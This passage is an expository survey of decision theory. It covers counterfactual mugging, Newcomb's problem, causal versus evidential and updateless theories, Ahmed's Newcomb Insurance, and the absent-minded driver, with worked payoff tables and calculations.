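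Backward induction misses this plan because it solves each branch of a chance node separately. The agent has no choice to make on the heads branch, but that branch is worth 10,000 or nothing depending on what she would do on the tails branch.

If she had known about the arrangement in advance, she could have bound herself to pay. Nesov suggests a contract under which she loses $1,000 if she refuses, making it cheaper to pay. In his story she has no such opportunity and no earlier plan to stick to. Paying therefore requires more than resolute choice, since she would be carrying out a plan she never made but would have made had she known in time.

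One reader of Nesov's post compared Omega to a neighbour who buys a $100 lottery ticket for you while you are out. The ticket had an even chance of winning $10,000, but it lost, and he would like his money back. Paying him seems right. Another reader replied that you have a continuing relationship with your neighbour and want to encourage such favours, but neither is true of Omega.

### Causal and evidential decision theory

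Philosophers disagree about how to calculate expected utility when an act is evidence about something it doesn't influence. Suppose $s$ is a hidden state of the world that the agent's act $a$ cannot affect. Evidential decision theory uses the probability of $s$ given that she does $a$, while causal decision theory uses the probability of $s$ whatever she does:

$$V_{\text{evidential}}(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\,u(a,s) \qquad V_{\text{causal}}(a) = \sum_s P(s)\,u(a,s)$$

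The standard example is Newcomb's problem. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected her to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. The values below are for a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time and an agent who, before considering her own choice, thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty.

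| | Opaque box empty | Opaque box full | Evidential value | Causal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | 0 | 1,000,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Take both | 1,000 | 1,001,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |

Evidential theorists take only one box because doing so is good evidence that it is full. Causal theorists take both because the contents are already fixed and the second box adds $1,000 whether or not the first is full.

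A medical example favours the causal theorists. Suppose a parasite makes people ill and also makes them more likely to pet kittens. Petting a kitten is pleasant and doesn't cause the infection, so it seems silly to refrain. But petting is evidence of having the parasite, so evidential theory recommends against it.

Neither theory recommends paying Omega, as LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* explains. Paying cannot cause the coin to have landed heads, and the agent already knows it landed tails, so paying isn't evidence of a reward either.

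### Evidence from the next act or from the whole plan

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, asked how each theory applies to an agent who acts, observes the result and acts again. They found that evidential theory has two natural extensions, in which the agent updates her beliefs either on her next act alone or on her whole plan, including what she would do in situations that may never arise. Causal theory has only one, because it never treats the agent's present or future acts as evidence. They proved that intervening on the whole plan gives the same probabilities for the next observation as intervening on the next act.

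One of their examples extends the parasite case. The agent has an even chance of being infected, which has a value of −10 for her. She can first see a doctor, which has a value of −4 and guarantees a cure. If she doesn't, she will certainly meet a kitten if she is healthy, but has only a one-in-five chance of meeting one if she is infected. Petting the kitten is worth 1, and agents like her pet it 80 per cent of the time if infected and 20 per cent if healthy.

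By evidential reasoning, she will leave the kitten alone if she meets one. She therefore has to compare seeing the doctor, which is worth −4, with staying away and not petting. Consider 100 agents like her who stay away:

| | Number of agents | Number whose second act fits the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Infected, no kitten | 40 | 20 |
| Infected, meets a kitten | 10 | 2 |
| Healthy, meets a kitten | 50 | 40 |

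If she updates only on her next act, she expects a 40 per cent chance of being ill without meeting a kitten. She has a 60 per cent chance of meeting one, and if she then leaves it alone, her chance of infection will be 2 in 42. Staying away is therefore worth

$$0.4 \times (-10) + 0.6 \times \tfrac{2}{42} \times (-10) \approx -4.3,$$

so she sees the doctor. If she updates on her whole plan, she considers only the 62 agents whose second act fits it, of whom 22 are infected. Staying away is then worth −10 × 22/62, or about −3.5, so she doesn't see the doctor. She has taken comfort from the fact that she would not pet a kitten, before meeting one.

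The exact result depends on an odd assumption in the model. An agent who meets no kitten has nothing to decide, but the model still assigns her a second act, which fits the plan half the time. If that act always fit the plan, 42 of the 82 remaining agents would be infected, and staying away would be worth about −5.1. An agent choosing whether to see the doctor would then do so under both versions. The two versions would still differ in what they count as evidence, but whether they recommend different acts in this example depends on that assumption.

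The causal agent sees the doctor, although she would pet the kitten if she stayed away. Staying away would be worth −5 + 0.6 = −4.4 to her.

Evidential agents can also have plans they won't carry out. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem may look inside the opaque box before choosing. If she updates on her whole plan, "look, then take only the opaque box" is worth 990,000. But once she has looked, her choice is no longer evidence about the contents, so she will take both boxes. She therefore refuses to look, even though looking is free. Good's theorem does not apply, because it assumes that her choice is not evidence about what she might learn.

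Causal agents have the opposite problem. If they can act before the prediction, they will pay $300,000 for a contract that fines them $2,000 for taking both boxes. The contract makes taking one box the better choice, so the predictor will fill that box. Signing is therefore worth $700,000, compared with $501,000 for not signing. The evidential agent would take one box anyway, so she doesn't need the contract.

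Everitt and colleagues judge a decision theory by whether it gets the agent the most utility. They conclude that neither causal nor evidential decision theory is the final answer by this standard, because causal agents do worse in Newcomb's problem and evidential agents do worse in the kitten problem.

### Ahmed's argument against causal theory

A common defence of taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is that nobody should choose an act if she knows of a specific alternative that would make her better off. In *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), Arif Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle also supports a principle about sequences of acts, and that causal decision theory violates the second principle. Schwarz discusses Ahmed's example, Newcomb Insurance, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*.

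The transparent box is now empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box. After choosing but before seeing the contents, she must bet on whether the prediction was accurate. A bet on accuracy wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet on inaccuracy wins $75 or loses $25.

| Plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet on accuracy | 125 | −75 |
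| One box, bet on inaccuracy | 75 | 75 |
| Two boxes, bet on accuracy | 25 | 25 |
| Two boxes, bet on inaccuracy | 175 | −25 |

By the time she bets, she is confident that the predictor was right, so she bets on accuracy. Knowing this, she can take one box or two at the first stage, depending on what she thinks the predictor expected. But "one box, bet on accuracy" is worse in both columns than "two boxes, bet on inaccuracy", and "two boxes, bet on accuracy" is worse in both than "one box, bet on inaccuracy". So whatever she does, she knows of another plan that would have left her better off.

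Schwarz calls a plan *choosable* if the agent could rationally pick it in a single choice among all the plans, and *implementable* if she could rationally follow it at each stage. One might expect the same plans to pass both tests when the agent's desires don't change and she updates her beliefs properly.

In Newcomb Insurance they don't. To get a choosable plan, Schwarz adds the option of letting a fair coin decide how many boxes to take, and assumes that the predictor can't foresee how it will land. The agent could then rationally plan to toss the coin and bet on inaccuracy, which is worth $75. But on the version of causal theory he prefers, she will instead take one box and bet on accuracy. Once she has decided to take one box, she is confident that the predictor expected this, so she expects to get $125.

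So the agent who chooses one act at a time expects more money than the one who adopts the choosable plan. Ahmed objects that, given the prediction, she could have had $175. Schwarz replies that she could get $175 only by making both choices differently, and she never controls both at once. At the first stage she has to treat her later bet like another person's act. Similarly, two players who betray each other in a prisoner's dilemma would both do better if both cooperated, but neither can bring that about alone.

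This is a good reply to the charge that she isn't making the most of her situation, but it has an unwelcome consequence, which Schwarz accepts. The agent should settle on betting on accuracy if she bets a minute after the first choice, but not if she makes both choices at once. She learns nothing in that minute and her desires don't change, so the only difference is which choices she controls at the same time.

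### The case for choosing plans

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) responds to such problems by changing what the agent takes herself to be choosing. On this theory, she treats her decision as the output of an abstract computation and asks what would follow from each possible output. She takes one box in Newcomb's problem because a predictor that models her accurately depends on the same computation. She also pets the kitten, even if doing so is evidence that she has a parasite or a gene, because whether she has it does not depend on that computation.

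Yudkowsky supports this distinction by asking what a causal agent would commit to in advance. Before the prediction, she would commit to taking one box if she could, because the commitment would cause the predictor to fill it. She would have no reason to commit to leaving kittens alone. He also argues that, on a large class of problems, causal and evidential agents who could modify themselves would choose to imitate timeless ones.

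According to LessWrong Wiki, timeless theory gives no clear answer about Omega's request, although Yudkowsky has argued for paying if the situation will recur. *Updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed, recommends paying. An updateless agent picks the plan with the highest expected utility by the probabilities she had before observing anything, and follows it. In the mugging she still gives heads a weight of one half, so she compares 4,950 for paying with 0 for refusing. Everitt and colleagues noted in 2015 that nobody had yet explicitly formalised either theory.

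A symmetrical version of the mugging makes the case for paying look stronger. Suppose Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives the agent $10,000 if she would also have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent who always pays gets $9,900 for certain, and one who always refuses gets nothing. A causal agent refuses after either result, because paying can't affect what she would have done in the other case. An evidential agent may pay here, if paying on heads is evidence that she would have paid on tails.

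Causal theorists can agree that it would be good for the agent to be the sort of person who pays, and that she should bind herself to paying if she can do so before the toss. They deny that this makes paying rational later. Yudkowsky reports their comparison with someone who rewards people for believing that the sky is green. The money might make the belief worth acquiring, but the sky would still be blue. The comparison isn't perfect, since Omega rewards the agent for what she would do, however she reasons. But it separates the benefit of having a disposition from the benefit of acting on it, and once the coin has landed, paying only loses her money.

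Updateless theory also has to specify which earlier probabilities to use. One reader of Nesov's post imagined No-mega, which gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. Let $p$ be the probability, before the agent meets either of them, that she will meet No-mega rather than Omega. The plan to pay Omega is worth 4,950(1 − p) and the plan to refuse is worth 10,000p, so she should pay only if $p$ is below about 0.33. An agent who updates can ignore No-mega once she has met Omega, but an updateless agent has to keep using the earlier probability. If she goes back far enough, she may have no good grounds for choosing any particular value of $p$. Machina's agent had a similar difficulty deciding when her decision tree began.

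All sides here can agree about which outcomes are good. In *Act Consequentialism without Free Rides*, Greene and Levinstein point out that act consequentialism has usually combined an account of the good with a decision theory, and that one can change the decision theory while keeping the account of the good. They propose counting "algorithmic" dependence, roughly the dependence between the outputs of different agents' decision procedures. In one of their cases, Molly considers not voting because a single vote is very unlikely to matter. If many supporters of her candidate reason as she does, her decision is connected to theirs even though it doesn't influence them. A consequentialist who counts such connections still judges acts by their consequences, but disagrees with the causal theorist about which consequences to credit to Molly's act.

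### The absent-minded driver

A similar problem can arise without a predictor. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a driver at a bar planning his route home by motorway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he has to spend the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and he won't remember whether he has already passed one.

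He can't plan to continue at the first exit and leave at the second, because he can't tell them apart. If he has to do the same thing at each with certainty, the best he can do is continue and get 1. But he can do better by randomising. If he continues with probability $p$ each time, his expected payoff is

$$4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2.$$

This is highest when $p$ is 2/3, which gives him 4/3.

Now suppose he reaches an exit while following this plan. On average, three trips include three visits to the first exit and two to the second, so he gives himself a 0.6 chance of being at the first. If he now chooses a single probability of continuing, to use here and at any later exit, his expected payoff is

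$$0.6\,(4p - 3p^2) + 0.4\,(4 - 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p - 1.8p^2.$$

This is highest, at 1.8, when $p$ is 1/3, while keeping to the plan gives 1.6. He apparently has a reason to change a plan he knew was best, though he always expected to reach an exit and his preferences haven't changed.

If he switched to 1/3, his credence of 0.6 would be too low, because a driver who continues only a third of the time should be 75 per cent confident that any exit he reaches is the first. Piccione and Rubinstein show that the only rule he would have no reason to revise is to continue with probability 4/9. But that rule is worth about 1.19 when judged from the bar, which is less than the original plan.

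Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, agree that the considerations at the bar differ from those on the road, but deny that there is any paradox. In their analysis, the driver controls only what he does at the exit in front of him, so he should hold his choice at the other exit fixed. If he expects to continue there with probability 2/3, his options are:

| | If this is the first exit (0.6) | If this is the second exit (0.4) | Expected payoff |
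|---|---|---|---|
| Leave now | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Continue now | ⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × 1 = 2 | 1 | 1.6 |

He is indifferent, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. This is true only when the probability of continuing is 2/3. If he expected to continue more often, he would prefer to leave now, and if less often, to continue now.

He will stick to the plan only if he also has the right credence. Piccione and Rubinstein consider another method of assigning credences, in which he divides the probability of each complete trip equally among the exits on it. He would then be 2/3 confident of being at the first exit. Continuing would be worth 5/3 and leaving 4/3, so he would always continue, even if he held his other choice fixed. They point out that someone using this method could accept a series of bets that loses money on average, which is a reason to prefer a credence of 0.6.

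Forgetting doesn't always create a conflict between plan and act. In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann and his colleagues describe a traveller who can buy a $30 lottery ticket at each of two stops he can't tell apart. From the first stop he has an even chance of reaching the second, and from there he has an even chance of reaching a place where each ticket pays $100. A ticket therefore loses $5 on average at the first stop and gains $20 at the second. The plan to buy whenever he can is worth −$5 + ½ × $20 = $5 on average. At either stop, he is 2/3 confident that he is at the first, so he expects a ticket to be worth about $3.33 more than it costs, and buying is the better act as well as the better plan.

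### How an agent should count her other choices

Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* compares the driver's problem to Newcomb's problem because his lack of memory makes his two decisions correlated. When he considers continuing at one exit, he has to work out whether that means he also continues at the other, or whether the other decision is a separate choice he should take as given.

The calculation that gives 1/3 mixes these answers. It assumes that his present choice determines what he will do at the next exit but not what he did at the last one, because the 0.6 still comes from the old plan. If his choice determined both, he would be choosing a plan for the whole trip, and the best plan is to continue with probability 2/3. If it determined neither, he would have no reason to leave the old plan. So he has a reason to change his mind only if he treats a past choice differently from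 a future one.

This difference may be reasonable, since he can still affect the future. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, discuss replies that divide up his control in different ways, including Itzhak Gilboa's, which treats the driver as two agents. In their original paper, they found some appeal both in holding the other choice fixed and in letting it change with the present one, but thought neither was right in every case. One alternative they suggest is to stop maximising expected utility at the exits, because "being at the second exit" partly depends on his own choices and so isn't the kind of state the standard theory assumes.

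An agent who judges each choice by holding her other choices fixed can also end up with a bad plan. Suppose she has to turn left or right twice, and will have forgotten her first turn when she makes the second. Two right turns are worth 10, two left turns are worth 4, and one of each is worth 0. If she expects her other turn to be left, turning left is worth 4 and turning right is worth 0. She can therefore turn left twice without making a mistake at either turn, even though she could have planned to turn right twice and got 10. Piccione and Rubinstein use an example with the same structure to show that this method can permit an inferior plan. To rule out such plans, she has to compare whole plans as well as single acts.
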